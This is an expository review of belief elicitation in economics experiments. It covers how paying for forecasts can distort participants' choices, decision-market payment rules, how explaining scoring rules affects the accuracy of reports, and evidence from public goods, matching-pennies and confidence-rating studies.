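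Suppose launching a product is equally likely to bring a profit of 0, 4, 8 or 12 million dollars, while dropping it brings 2 million for certain. Launching is better for the firm because its average profit is 6 million. The firm pays an expert according to how well they forecast the profit, using Oesterheld and Conitzer's version of the quadratic rule. An honest forecast scores 1, the maximum, if the firm drops the product, but averages 0.25 if the firm launches it. The expert can therefore expect more pay for recommending that the firm drop the product, because the profit from dropping it is easier to predict.

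Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no payment rule can fully avoid this problem. If the firm is to give the expert no reason to offer bad advice, it can strictly reward honest reports of the recommended action's expected value to the firm, but not of anything else about the action's results, such as the variance of the profit or the probability of a loss. Any reward for those reports would make some actions more attractive to the expert for reasons that don't matter to the firm. The firm can still pay separately for predictions of evidence it will see whichever action it takes, just as a researcher can safely ask about a fixed state.

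All the rules that work are equivalent to selling or giving the expert shares in the project. Suppose each share pays $1 for every million dollars of profit, and the price starts near zero and rises by 10 cents with each share sold. An expert who recommends launching and expects a profit of $6 million should buy until the price reaches $6, which means about 60 shares and an average gain of about $180. If the expert recommends dropping the product and expects $2 million, they should buy about 20 shares, for an average gain of about $20. The firm can infer the expected profit from the number of shares bought, and the expert earns more by recommending the better action. The firm has to use the same price list for every action.

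If there are several experts, the firm shouldn't let any of them hold a negative number of shares, because an expert who did would profit from failure. The market for the product launch has the same problem.

A firm that wants detailed forecasts for every option can get them by choosing partly at random. It might take the recommended action 95 percent of the time and the other one 5 percent of the time. It can check only the forecast for the action it takes, and it divides that forecast's score by the probability of taking that action. If it takes the unlikely action, the score is therefore multiplied by 20. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) explains that this scaling makes the expected score independent of how likely the firm is to take each action. The result resembles the counterfactual scoring rule, but nobody has to know what would have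 happened under the other action. However, the firm has to do something it believes to be worse one time in twenty, and few boards would agree to that for an important decision.

The firm can also make advisers compete. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) has two or more advisers compete for a fixed total reward, so that one's gain is another's loss. An easily predicted action raises everyone's accuracy, but this no longer benefits any single adviser. Hudson proves that the incentive to steer the decision then disappears, and the firm can choose the action it likes best. The proof covers equilibrium, when each adviser responds optimally to the others, but doesn't rule out deals between advisers.

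### Predicting what one will learn

People can also influence what they themselves will believe later, or at least what they will say they believe. Chambers and Lambert's paper is mainly about how to ask a student, before a test, how sure they expect to be afterwards about whether they passed. Two students may both think they have a 50 percent chance of passing, though one expects to have no idea how it went and the other expects to know for certain.

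A 2018 draft by Chambers and Lambert shows that paying for the accuracy of both a forecast and an earlier prediction of that forecast fails, because the forecaster can gain by moving the later forecast toward the prediction. Suppose a student predicts that they will be 70 percent sure of passing, but after the test they are 90 percent sure. If the firm or researcher uses equal quadratic payments for the two reports, the student maximizes their expected payment by reporting 80 percent after the test. This makes the later forecast slightly less accurate but the earlier prediction look more accurate. Chambers and Lambert prove that no pair of payments works if one depends only on the two reports and the other only on the later report and the result.

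Their solution is based on how much the student values being able to wait. A student could take $6 now, or wait until after the test and then choose between a bet that pays $10 for a pass and one that pays $10 for a fail. The student who will learn nothing expects $5 from waiting and should take the $6. The one who will know the result expects $10 and should wait. The researcher can find out how much the student expects to learn by offering many such choices, or by drawing one at random after the student has stated their beliefs.

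A student who can fail on purpose could abuse this offer by waiting, betting on failing and collecting $10. The draft's main protocol for a pass-fail test avoids this by having the student choose, after the test, between a fixed amount and a bet on passing, so no bet pays out for failing. With a fixed amount of $5, waiting is worth $5 to the student who will learn nothing and $7.50 to the one who will learn everything.

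The draft also points out that under the quadratic rule, someone who expects to learn more expects to earn more from a later forecast. This is harmless unless people can affect how much they learn, in which case paying for a forecast also rewards them for getting information.

### Two choices with news in between

In their April 2026 presentation slides, *Nondistortionary elicitation of beliefs in dynamic problems*, Pęski and Stewart extend their theory to people who make one choice, learn something, and then make another. A researcher can ask a question before the person receives the new information or after the last choice, and the timing matters a great deal.

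Suppose a participant can take a safe $8 or try a quiz question they haven't seen yet, which pays $10 for a correct answer. They think they have a 60 percent chance of knowing the answer and a 40 percent chance of having to guess between two options. The quiz question is also worth $8 on average, so the participant is indifferent.

If the researcher asks for expected earnings before showing the question, the honest answer is $8 for either option, and the BDM mechanism pays the same on average for both. If the researcher asks after the participant has answered, the honest answer for the safe option is still $8, and a $10 BDM prize is worth $8.20 on average. For the quiz, the forecast is worth $10 to someone who knows the answer and $6.25 to someone who guesses, for an average of $8.50. Asking later therefore gives people who were indifferent a reason to choose the quiz, and it will also sway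 some who slightly prefer the safe option.

The slides prove a similar result for any payment rule, using a student who has an average of 80 and can take an optional test that counts for a quarter of the final grade. A researcher can ask for the expected final average before the student takes the test, but not after. Asking whether the final average will fall below a threshold, such as 75, fails at either time. Suppose the test has 100 true-or-false questions. A student who is sure of 60 answers and guesses the other 40 expects a score of 80, and so does one who is sure of 40 and two-thirds sure of each of the rest. Both are indifferent about taking the test, but only the second could end up with an average below 75.

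The table summarizes which questions a researcher can ask, again allowing for changes of units.

| What the first choice can affect | Before the last choice | After the last choice |
|---|---|---|
| Neither what the person learns nor the state | Expected payoff, a continuous function of later beliefs, or the sum of the two | The state itself, or the payoff from the second choice if the two payoffs simply add up |
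| How much the person learns | Expected payoff, a quantity that depends only on the state, or the sum of the two | Nothing |
| The state | Expected payoff | Nothing |

For the first two rows, the slides prove that no other questions work, but only under further conditions, such as the new information being useful for the last choice. The last column is still surprisingly strict, because it rules out even questions about a fixed state, which are always safe when there is only one choice.

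Suppose a quiz question has two possible answers, A and B, and a correct answer pays $10. A participant thinks A and B are equally likely to be right, but can pay $4 for a hint that would make them 80 percent sure of one or the other. The hint would raise their expected winnings by only $3, so they shouldn't buy it. The researcher then offers up to $20 under the quadratic rule for answering "How likely is A to be right?" after the quiz. The hint would raise the expected payment for this forecast from $15.00 to $16.80. If a coin toss decides whether the quiz or the forecast counts, and the participant pays for the hint only if the quiz counts, buying the hint leaves them 40 cents better off on average. The researcher could safely ask the same question before offering the hint, when the honest answer is 50 percent whether or not the participant plans to buy it.

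More obviously, paying people to forecast their own choices can influence those choices. The slides describe an oncologist who orders either a blood test or a biopsy, then chooses between chemotherapy and monitoring the patient. A researcher asks, "How likely are you to prescribe chemotherapy?" and offers up to $100 under the quadratic rule. A doctor who says 90 percent will get $99 for prescribing it and $19 for not prescribing it, whatever the test shows.

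Even if the doctor would never change a treatment for money, the question could affect which test they order. Suppose chemotherapy gives a patient with a high tumour count ten extra months of good health, but its side effects are as bad for every patient as losing five such months. The doctor thinks a high count is 50 percent likely, so chemotherapy is worthwhile only if the test raises that probability. The biopsy is more informative than the blood test, but it is as bad for the patient as losing one month of good health.

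| Test | Possible results | Average benefit, after the cost of the test | Chance of chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test | Probability of a high count becomes 60% or 40%, equally likely | 0.5 months | 50% |
| Biopsy, first belief | Becomes 80% or 20%, equally likely | 0.5 months | 50% |
| Biopsy, second belief | 30% chance of becoming certain, otherwise falls to about 29% | 0.5 months | 30% |

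The doctor is indifferent between the tests under either belief about the biopsy. Moving from the first belief to the second changes the honest answer after a biopsy, but not after a blood test. The same pattern ruled out questions in the static theory, and for the same reason no payment rule can keep the doctor indifferent between the tests at every belief between the first and the second.

The researcher could instead ask the doctor, before the doctor orders a test, how many months of good health they expect the patient to gain, or how likely the tumour count is to be high. The first question is about the payoff. The answer to the second is 50 percent whichever test the doctor orders, because a test can change what the doctor will believe about this patient but not what they expect to believe on average.

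## Deciding whether to pay and what to tell participants

Sometimes a researcher wants to ask a question that no payment rule can reward safely, such as how likely someone is to have passed a 20-question test. The researcher can ask it without paying, pay very little, keep the question secret until the test is over, or ask something else. The researcher also has to decide how much to explain. Participants who know exactly how a forecast earns money can exploit the payment, and experiments suggest that a full explanation can also make honest people's reports worse.

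### Four ways to avoid a distortion

If forecasts are unpaid, participants can't earn more by changing their decisions to make their forecasts more accurate. The researcher can also ask questions whose answers can't be scored, as Enke and Graeber did with their lottery question. But people then have less reason to think hard, and nothing offsets other motives for misreporting. Healy gives the example of a salesperson who wants to appear more confident than they are, and mentions people who use their stated beliefs to justify selfish behaviour. Unpaid questions are therefore least reliable when the honest answer would be embarrassing. In games, merely asking for a forecast may also change how people play.

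A small forecast payment limits how much participants would give up in the main task for a better forecast. Suppose the forecast prize is $1, the researcher uses the BDM mechanism, and a coin toss decides whether the main task or the forecast counts. An honest forecast is worth between 50 cents and $1 if it counts, so no participant gains by giving up more than 50 cents of expected earnings in the main task.

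That can still allow a large change in behaviour if the choices are worth almost the same. In an earlier example, a person estimated 62 percent because they thought the truth was either 50 or 80. Moving the estimate to 50 cost them only 14 cents on average, so the prize for the certainty question would have to be below about 80 cents to keep them at 62. With an 80-cent prize, a certainty report that is ten percentage points off costs them about a fifth of a cent on average, so they have little reason to be careful. A small enough prize removes the distortion completely for some questions, but no prize does so for a threshold question.

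Paying a little may be worse than paying nothing. Healy describes a study by Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) in which high-school students collected money for charity. The unpaid students collected the most, followed by the well-paid ones and then the poorly paid ones. Healy questions whether collecting donations is much like a typical experimental task, and reporting a probability takes less effort than collecting donations.

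A researcher who reveals the question only after the choice can pay any amount for the forecast without changing that choice. Niederle and Vesterlund did this when they asked participants to guess their rank after finishing all the sums. But the surprise works only once, and Pęski and Stewart think it is unlikely to be effective when participants make repeated choices and answer more than one belief question. A researcher who saves the question for the end of the last round gets only one fresh forecast from each person. A surprise also doesn't help if the person can still affect the result, as when a student makes a forecast just before taking the test.

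Hiding the question can also mislead people, even if the experimenter tells them truthfully, as is common practice, that the study has several parts and that they will get the instructions for each part when it begins. Pęski and Stewart would call the surprise misleading if the design relies on participants believing they can earn the most by treating the choice in isolation. In the quiz with the $5 quadratic prize, someone who tried to answer correctly could work out afterwards that a deliberately wrong answer would have paid more, and might reasonably distrust the next experimenter's assurances.

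Changing the question is the only option here that lets the researcher pay well and announce the payment in advance without affecting the participant's choice. But it measures something different, which people may find harder to think about. In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, Healy advises against eliciting means at all, because a mean has to be calculated and paying for it requires extra assumptions. Healy prefers a bonus for guessing the number correctly. That is good advice for a number the participant can't influence, such as someone else's test score, but a bonus for guessing their own score gives participants a reason to make it easy to guess, so asking for an expected score is safer.

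### Whether payment improves the reports

The case for leaving a question unpaid is stronger if payment does little to improve the answers. Healy, who wrote a guide to belief elicitation with Greg Leo, reviews the evidence in lecture slides from 2026 and finds studies on both sides.

Healy argues for paying because money gives people a reason to take their time and can outweigh motives like the salesperson's. Unpaid participants tend to give convenient answers such as 50 or 100 percent. In several studies, payment brought people's probabilities closer to those implied by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. In others, it made people better at predicting what players would do in a game. Payment also tends to make answers less noisy, so a researcher who pays can detect an effect with fewer participants.

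But people generally dislike lying, so many will report honestly without being paid. Healy warns that a complicated payment rule may weaken this motive and add little incentive of its own, because small errors barely reduce the payment under the usual rules. Trautmann and van de Kuilen asked people for the probabilities of an event and its opposite, which should add up to 100 percent, and the answers did so more often when people weren't paid for them. Burfurd and Wilkening (2022) found that payment reduced errors among people with a basic grasp of Bayes' rule. It didn't help the others when they had to revise a probability, and it made their answers worse when the new evidence was worthless and they should have left the probability unchanged.

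So payment seems to help people who understand both the problem and the reward. That makes the explanation of the reward important.

### What happened when researchers explained the payment

In early experiments, people reported probabilities too close to 50 percent, and researchers eventually blamed risk aversion. Danz and colleagues cite several reviews of this work, including Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021). The binarized scoring rule pays in chances of winning a prize, which should have solved the problem. Danz and colleagues tested whether it did, using a task in which they knew the honest answer.

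The researchers ran five versions of the experiment with about 60 Pittsburgh students in each. In every round, the computer picked either a red urn or a blue urn, and the screen showed the chance that it had picked the red one, such as three in ten. Students reported how likely the urn was to be red, then reported again after seeing a ball from the urn, and again after seeing a second ball. The researchers paid for one of the three reports in each of two of the ten rounds, with a prize of $8.

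The first report in each round matters most because students only had to repeat the number on the screen. All the students read that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning. The versions differed in what else students learned about the payment.

| What students saw besides the assurance | False first reports | When the true chance was 50% | When it was 20, 30, 70 or 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
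| Description of the rule, and exact chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| Short description of the rule, no numbers | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| Nothing | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |

Only 15 percent of the students with full details repeated the number correctly in all ten rounds, compared with 50 percent of those who had only the assurance. False reports from the first group were off by about 17 percentage points on average. When the true chance wasn't 50 percent, more than half of the false reports fell between the true chance and 50 percent.

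The numbers on the screen make such reports tempting. Suppose a student knows that the chance of red is 80 percent. Reporting 70 instead of 80 lowers the chance of winning from 96 to 91 percent if the urn is red and raises it from 36 to 51 percent if the urn is blue. The overall chance of winning drops from 84 to 83 percent because red is four times as likely as blue, but gaining 15 points in exchange for 5 looks like a good trade. One student wrote that they mostly stayed near 50 because it gave them a 75 percent chance of the $8 whichever urn it was. Students who disliked risk were no more likely than others to do this.

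In the fifth version, students started with only the assurance, but after each round they saw what chance of winning their reports had earned. False reports rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two, as students learned how the payment worked. In a separate test, 162 people chose directly between pairs of winning chances, with no mention of beliefs, and most didn't choose the pair with the highest overall chance. The false reports therefore seem to come from the incentives themselves, not from confusion about the question.

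These errors can reverse a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated Niederle and Vesterlund's tournament experiment online with 147 students, using the binarized rule to ask about rank. Among students who didn't see the rule's details, men put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women with similar scores did, which partly explained why more men entered the tournament. Among students who saw the details, the confidence gap was only 4 points and not statistically significant, and controlling for confidence did not reduce the gender gap in entry. A researcher with only the second group would have concluded that confidence played no part in the gender gap in entry.

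The evidence that withholding the details helps is less clear for hard questions. In an unfinished study, Healy and Kagel put participants in pairs who had to agree on each report through a chat window. Pairs who didn't see the payment details did best on easy questions and worst on hard ones. Healy suggests that the details distract people from an easy problem but may help them focus on a difficult one. The second and third urn reports, which require calculation, don't fit this explanation. When participants saw the full details, 33 percent of these reports were more than 15 points from the correct answer, compared with 25 to 28 percent in most of the other groups.

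The chats also show that people rarely set out to exploit a payment. Five of the 34 pairs using the binarized rule discussed manipulating their chances, as did one of the 33 using a BDM list and none of the 27 given no details. Many more were confused. But these pairs were answering questions about events such as coin flips and marble draws, where they could not expect to earn more by answering dishonestly. In a design that rewards a wrong answer in the main task, someone looking for a way to earn more would find one.

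### Online participants

Students in a laboratory can ask questions and have little else to do, while people who take part from home may be in a hurry and can use the internet.

*Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (Burdea and Woon, 2021) compared three ways of paying 470 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. One group received a flat 20 cents for each belief they reported. The second group received bonuses determined by the BDM mechanism, and the third received bonuses determined by the binarized rule. Participants gave probabilities for die rolls and similar events, for the truth of factual statements, and for whether other people would know the facts.

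On average, the three groups were equally accurate about the events with known probabilities, though the two complex rules improved accuracy among less educated participants. Participants paid the flat fee took the least time, and people found the BDM mechanism the hardest to understand. On questions about facts and about other people, those paid the flat fee were the most likely to answer exactly 50 percent, and those under the binarized rule the least likely. An answer of 50 percent can reflect real uncertainty or a lack of effort. Burdea and Woon conclude that a complex rule may be worth the trouble for unfamiliar questions, because it gets people to form an opinion, but not for easy ones.

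*A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, a related paper by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, is less favourable to the binarized rule. It compared the same two rules with unpaid answers. According to a summary by 190 Research Blog, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, neither rule improved average accuracy, and the binarized rule led to systematically larger errors than not paying. People who were good with probabilities made smaller errors under the BDM mechanism, but their skill didn't help them under the binarized rule. This is another reason to choose BDM for a quiz, in addition to the fact that it doesn't affect which answer participants choose.

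Payment can also change what people know. In *Incentives, Search Engines, and the Elicitation of Subjective Beliefs*, Grewenig, Lergetporer and colleagues (2019) surveyed 3,696 people in Germany and weighted the sample to represent the population. They asked how much full-time workers earn on average with a university degree and with no professional degree, and how much the country spends per school pupil. About half of the respondents, chosen at random, could earn a bonus of about a third of a euro for a roughly correct answer.

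The bonus had almost no effect on the answers about earnings, but it made the answers about school spending more accurate. This seems to be because people could look up the spending figure, which the German statistical office publishes, whereas the researchers had calculated the earnings figures themselves. Respondents who could earn the bonus were also more likely to give numbers that matched the top search results. In a new sample of more than 4,000 people, the researchers offered no bonus but encouraged some respondents to use a search engine. This had almost the same effect on the answers about spending as the bonus did.

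If the aim is to learn what people already believe, this improvement is an error. The same could happen in an online quiz, where participants who know they can earn money by forecasting whether their answer is right can look up the answer before they forecast. They will then seem much better at judging their own knowledge than they are.

### Instructions that are true

Researchers who withhold the payment formula usually replace it with an assurance, such as "You will earn the most on average by choosing what you think is best and then reporting truthfully." Pęski and Stewart point out that a researcher can honestly say this only if the question is incentivizable. The researcher must also use a payment rule that works for that question. In the quiz with the $5 quadratic prize, the question is incentivizable, but the assurance would be false because the payment rule doesn't work for it.

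Because nobody could influence the urn, Danz and colleagues could promise their students that accuracy paid best. Participants can influence their own test results, so in a study of test performance the same promise is also a claim about how to take the test, and that claim may be false. Honest reporting is still best once the choice is final, under any proper scoring rule, if participants are paid in chances of winning a prize and a random draw decides which of the two parts is paid.

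| Design | What the researcher can truthfully say |
|---|---|
| Safe question with a suitable payment rule | "You have the best chance of winning if you choose the answer you think is best and then say what you really believe." |
| Paid question that can distort the choice | "Once you have made your choice, you have the best chance of winning if you say what you really believe." |
| Surprise question | "You will get the instructions for the next part when this part is over." |
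| Unpaid question | "Your answer to this question does not affect your earnings. Please tell us what you really think." |

Participants who don't see the formula are less likely to discover a profitable way to cheat, but the first assurance is false whenever such a way exists, even if nobody finds it. They also have only the researcher's word to rely on. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about hiding the rule completely, even though hiding it worked best in their experiment and only one of the 60 students who weren't given details asked to see them afterwards. The short description without numbers is a reasonable compromise, since it did almost as well. Healy's toolbox similarly recommends explaining the BDM list in the opening instructions or in an optional pop-up window, and leaving it off the screen where people decide.

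For a quiz in which both parts offer the same $10 prize and the forecast uses the BDM mechanism, the instructions might read:

> In Part 1, you choose an answer. If it is right, you can win $10. In Part 2, you say how likely your answer is to be right, from 0 to 100 percent. You can win $10 here too. At the end, the computer will toss a coin to decide which part counts, so you can't win both prizes. You have the best chance of winning if you choose the answer you think is most likely to be right, and then say how likely you really think it is. You can click here to see how we pay for Part 2.

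The pop-up can then describe the list of choices between a bet on the participant's answer and a lottery with known odds.

A few questions will show whether people have understood:

1. "You think B is the most likely answer, and you are sure that D is wrong. Which answer should you choose to have the best chance of winning, counting both parts?" (B)
2. "You think your answer has a 60 percent chance of being right. What should you report?" (60 percent)
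3. "Can you win money in both parts?" (No)

Burdea and Woon reminded participants of the instructions after a first mistake, gave them the correct answer after a second, and then let them continue. This keeps people from giving up in frustration, but some will continue without understanding the rule. The researcher should therefore record the mistakes and check whether the results depend on those participants.

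The first question also tests the design. With the $5 quadratic prize and the $1 quiz prize, the correct answer for many participants would be D. If B isn't correct for every belief that fits the description, the researcher should change the payment or the question before running the study.

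## Measuring whether a belief question changed behaviour

The four-step check shows whether a payment gives people a reason to change what they do in the main task, but it can't show whether they do. Some people overlook the opportunity or refuse it. Others behave differently because a question about their partner or their chances, regardless of payment, makes them think about something they would otherwise have ignored. To find out whether behaviour changed, a researcher has to compare people who get the belief question with people who don't.

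### Three groups

The researcher assigns participants at random to three groups, all with the same main task:

1. The first group gets no belief question.
2. The second group answers the belief question, knowing that the answer won't affect their earnings.
3. The third group answers the same question and can earn money for accuracy.

Comparing a group asked no belief question with a group asked an unpaid one measures the effect of asking, and comparing the unpaid group with a paid group measures the effect of paying. If the three groups average 12.0, 12.6 and 11.8 correct answers on a 20-question quiz, asking raised scores by 0.6 and paying lowered them by 0.8. A researcher who had left out the unpaid group would see a drop of only 0.2 and might decide that the question was harmless.

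The comparison is fair only if the groups are otherwise treated the same. Everyone who will get the question should know about it before they choose, because a question they don't expect can't affect their choice. If a coin toss decides whether the paid group is paid for the quiz or the forecast, everyone else should also be paid for the quiz only half the time. They could receive a fixed amount the other half, close to what the paid group earns from forecasting, since extra income alone can change how people treat risk.

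Neither difference proves that anyone gamed the payment. People asked an unpaid question have no payment to game, so an effect of asking must come from something else, such as a new thought or an interruption. Paying gives people a reason to game the forecast, but it also gives them a reason to think harder about it, and someone who thinks harder may honestly change their mind about the choice.

A fourth group can help separate gaming from harder thinking. In the earlier quiz with a $5 forecast prize, the quadratic rule and the BDM mechanism both make people think about their chance of being right, but only the quadratic rule rewards deliberately wrong answers. The researcher can give each question a choice that nearly everyone knows is wrong. If people pick those choices more often under the quadratic rule than under BDM, gaming is the most likely explanation.

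### Contributions to a shared fund

*The effects of (incentivized) belief elicitation in public goods experiments* (Gächter and Renner, 2010) compared all three conditions. Its 204 participants played a public goods game in 51 groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds. In this game, each member decides how much money to keep and how much to put into a shared fund, which the experimenter increases and divides equally among the group. In a typical version, each member has 20 tokens, and every token in the fund pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four members. A contributor therefore loses 0.6 tokens on every token they give, but everyone ends up with 32 tokens if all contribute everything and only 20 if nobody contributes.

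In this experiment, participants who estimated the others' contributions without pay contributed about as much as those who made no estimates. Participants paid for accurate estimates contributed more, mainly in rounds 6 to 10. Their contributions also followed their estimates slightly more closely.

It isn't clear why paying for a forecast would make people more generous. One possibility is that steady contributions are easier to forecast, which gives group members an extra reason to keep them steady. A group is equally easy to forecast whether nobody or everybody contributes, but its members earn more when everybody does. Another possibility is that thinking harder about the others made people more willing to match their contributions. The three-group comparison can't distinguish these explanations. A researcher could test the first by paying participants to forecast the contributions of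 a different group, whose behaviour they can't influence.

In an earlier public goods experiment, which Croson published in 2000, people who estimated the others' contributions gave less than people who didn't. Wilcox and Feltovich commented on Croson's article in *Thinking Like a Game Theorist* (2000), where they report a similar experiment in which asking for estimates made no such difference. They found small design differences that might explain the conflicting results, but none that fully satisfied them, and concluded that it may be hard to predict when a belief question will affect play.

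These experiments used the same kind of game, but the belief question lowered contributions in some, raised them in others and sometimes had no effect. A researcher therefore can't correct for a belief question by adding or subtracting a standard amount. The size of the forecast payment doesn't explain all the effects, because Croson also found large effects in a prisoner's dilemma where players guessed what their partner would do and earned nothing for being right.

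### A game with one large prize

For *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, a 2008 draft of an article published in 2009, Rutström and Wilcox chose a game in which they expected any effect of a belief question to be easy to detect. The game is a version of matching pennies, where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. One of the two possible matches is worth 19 times as much as the other.

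| | Column player chooses left | Column player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Row player chooses up | Row player gets $3.80 | Column player gets $0.20 |
| Row player chooses down | Column player gets $0.20 | Row player gets $0.20 |

The 264 students played 36 rounds, always with the same anonymous partner. Forty pairs only played the game. In another 46 pairs, each player first guessed the partner's choice, for no pay. In the remaining 46 pairs, each player stated the probability of the partner's choice in steps of ten percentage points and earned up to 10 cents a round for this forecast under the quadratic rule.

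The column players behaved much the same in all three conditions, but the row players did not. In the first 12 rounds, row players in the pairs with paid probabilities chose "up" at a different rate from those in the pairs with no question (p = 0.04 on one test and 0.055 on another) and those in the pairs with unpaid guesses (p = 0.023 and 0.026). By the last 12 rounds the conditions looked alike. There was no significant difference over all 36 rounds, so comparing only the overall averages would have missed the early effect.

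The researchers also fitted a learning model to estimate row players' initial beliefs from their choices. Without a belief question, row players acted as if their partner had an 89 percent chance of choosing left in the first round, but only 40 percent of partners did. When row players were paid to state probabilities, their estimated belief was 45 percent, and 35 percent of partners chose left. These players also seemed to hold their initial beliefs more firmly, as if they had about five rounds of experience, compared with a third of a round for players who weren't asked. Those who weren't asked needed perhaps twenty rounds to catch up in accuracy.

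The simple tests are only moderately convincing. Rutström and Wilcox made 24 comparisons, covering both players, four ways of dividing up the rounds and three pairs of conditions, and one or two would probably have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The learning model shows a much clearer difference between paid probabilities and no question (p = 0.001), but that result depends on the model being roughly right. Its estimates of the starting beliefs are also imprecise, especially the 89 percent.

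### Why attention is a better explanation than money

Rutström and Wilcox suspect that the question changed what row players thought about. They think the $3.80 prize draws row players to "up" before they have considered much else. Stating a probability for the partner's choice makes row players see the game from the partner's side and notice that a partner who expects "up" has good reason to avoid "left". Column players have no large prize to distract them, so the question adds little to what they were already considering. In an abstract quoted by the blog Overcoming Bias, Rutström and Wilcox suggest that the question may be a "substitute for experience". Pęski and Stewart also think the effect may be cognitive, in which case their theory of incentives would not cover it.

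The payments support this reading. Each player could earn 10 cents for the forecast, which was half of the column player's only prize but less than 3 percent of the row player's largest one. If players had been chasing the forecast money, the column players should have changed more. The 10 cents was also available in every round, but the effect faded as players gained experience. A row player's choice between up and down also doesn't affect whether the forecast for that round comes true.

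The experiment can't show that payment was necessary. The unpaid players only had to guess left or right, while the paid players had to choose among eleven probabilities in a table of payments. The harder question could have caused the effect by itself. An unpaid group choosing among the same eleven probabilities would have settled this, so a three-group test should use the same question in the paid and unpaid groups.

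If stating a belief changes a player's choice, researchers can't explain that choice by treating the belief as an independent measure of what would have caused it. In the study's game, estimates based on the partner's past moves predicted row players' choices somewhat better than the players' stated beliefs did.

### Experiments that found no effect

In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, Nyarko and Schotter (2002) considered whether their belief question might focus players' attention. Pairs of students at New York University played a simple game 60 times. In one experiment, 28 students also stated the probability of each choice their partner might make, for up to 10 cents a round. In another, 26 students played without the question. Nyarko and Schotter estimated how much weight each player gave to the partner's older moves and found no significant difference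 between the two groups (p = 0.17).

The comparison was small. Students who play together for 60 rounds influence each other, so the number of independent observations is closer to the number of pairs, which was 14 with the question and 13 without. Rutström and Wilcox point out that the payoffs in this game are fairly even, so no prize stands out enough to distract a player from considering what the partner will do.

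The table compares what the game and the forecast could pay in each round.

| Players | Pay from the game | Most a forecast could earn | Did play change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row players, Rutström and Wilcox | $0, $0.20 or $3.80 | $0.10 | Yes, in early rounds |
| Column players, Rutström and Wilcox | $0 or $0.20 | $0.10 | No |
| All players, Nyarko and Schotter | $0.10 to $0.30 | $0.10 | No clear change |
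| Both players, Croson's prisoner's dilemma | 25 to 85 units | Nothing | Yes |

Play changed where the forecast prize was smallest relative to the game's payoffs. This result comes from a small set of games, and Rutström and Wilcox offer their explanation as a conjecture. Still, the result suggests that cutting the forecast prize may not remove an effect of this kind.

*Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2004) also found that stating beliefs had mostly insignificant effects on later choices. Participants played 14 different games once each and stated beliefs about their opponents. They seemed to pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when stating beliefs than when choosing, and in almost half of the games their choice wasn't the best one given the belief they stated. So a belief question can make people think about their opponent while they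 answer it without changing how they play afterwards.

### Players who become predictable

Nyarko and Schotter were also concerned that two players could collude to earn more from their forecasts. A player can't choose the partner's move, but two players who stay paired can make each other easy to forecast by following a pattern. This was tempting because the game always divided 40 cents between them, so following a pattern would not reduce their combined earnings from the game.

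In equilibrium, each player picks one of the two options at random 40 percent of the time. An accurate forecast of such a partner earns 7.6 cents a round on average, whereas a forecast of a perfectly predictable partner earns the full 10 cents. Suppose both players follow a pattern that divides the 40 cents in about the usual way. A player who breaks it gains 10 or 15 cents once. If the pattern then collapses, that player loses about 2.4 cents in each later round, so keeping to the pattern is worthwhile as long as at least seven more rounds will follow it. With a forecast prize of $1 instead of 10 cents, the loss would be 24 cents a round, and a single further round would be enough to make up for not breaking the pattern. (Near the end of the game the temptation to break it wins, and players who foresee this may never start.)

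Nyarko and Schotter kept the prize small for this reason. Students could earn at most $6.00 from forecasting, and the researchers found no sign of coordinated play. The students' earnings support this finding. Those with fixed partners made an average of $4.26 from their forecasts, less than the $4.50 they would have received for reporting 50 percent in every round. If they had been making themselves predictable, they should have earned much more. Another 28 students, who changed partners at random after each round and so could not build a pattern together, earned about the same ($4.16).

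Comparing fixed partners with rotating partners is a useful addition to the three groups in any repeated game. Predictable play is a plausible cause if payment changes play only when partners stay together, but the researcher should look for another explanation if payment changes play just as much when partners rotate.

### Confidence ratings in psychology

Psychologists have long studied how being asked a question affects people, usually without paying for the answers. They call it reactivity when measuring people's performance or thoughts changes how they perform. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, reviewed the evidence on asking people about their own thinking while they work on a task.

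One analysis in the review pooled 94 studies in which people spoke their thoughts aloud. Doing so didn't change their performance unless they also had to explain their thinking, which improved it. Another analysis pooled studies in which people learned pairs of words and rated how likely they were to remember them. Making the ratings slightly improved memory for related words and had no effect on memory for unrelated ones, although the effects varied widely and there were few studies. These results fit the idea that a question has an effect when it makes people think about something they would otherwise have passed over.

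Confidence ratings are closest to the question "How likely is your answer to be right?" Much of the evidence comes from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which people complete visual patterns. In one experiment in the review, students who rated their confidence after each problem scored higher than students who didn't. But *Sophisticated Statistics Cannot Compensate for Method Effects If Quantifiable Structure Is Compromised* describes a study in which senior managers who gave such ratings scored significantly lower, even after the researchers allowed for general reasoning ability. In a study with older adults, the ratings helped people who were already confident in their reasoning and harmed people who weren't, which may explain why the results conflict.

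*Do confidence ratings prime confidence?* (Double and Birney, 2019) tested whether the word "confident" was responsible. After each of 12 problems, one group rated how confident they were in their answer, a second rated how confident they were that two coloured squares matched, and a third rated how closely the squares matched. This controls well for interruption, because everyone had to stop and rate something.

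Average scores were almost equal, at 7.06, 7.18 and 6.88. But participants who had predicted high scores for themselves did better in both groups that saw the word "confident", including the group whose rating had nothing to do with the test. In a second experiment, asking "How confident are you that you answered the previous item correctly?" again affected people with high and low expectations differently, while asking "How likely is it?" had no clear effect of this kind.

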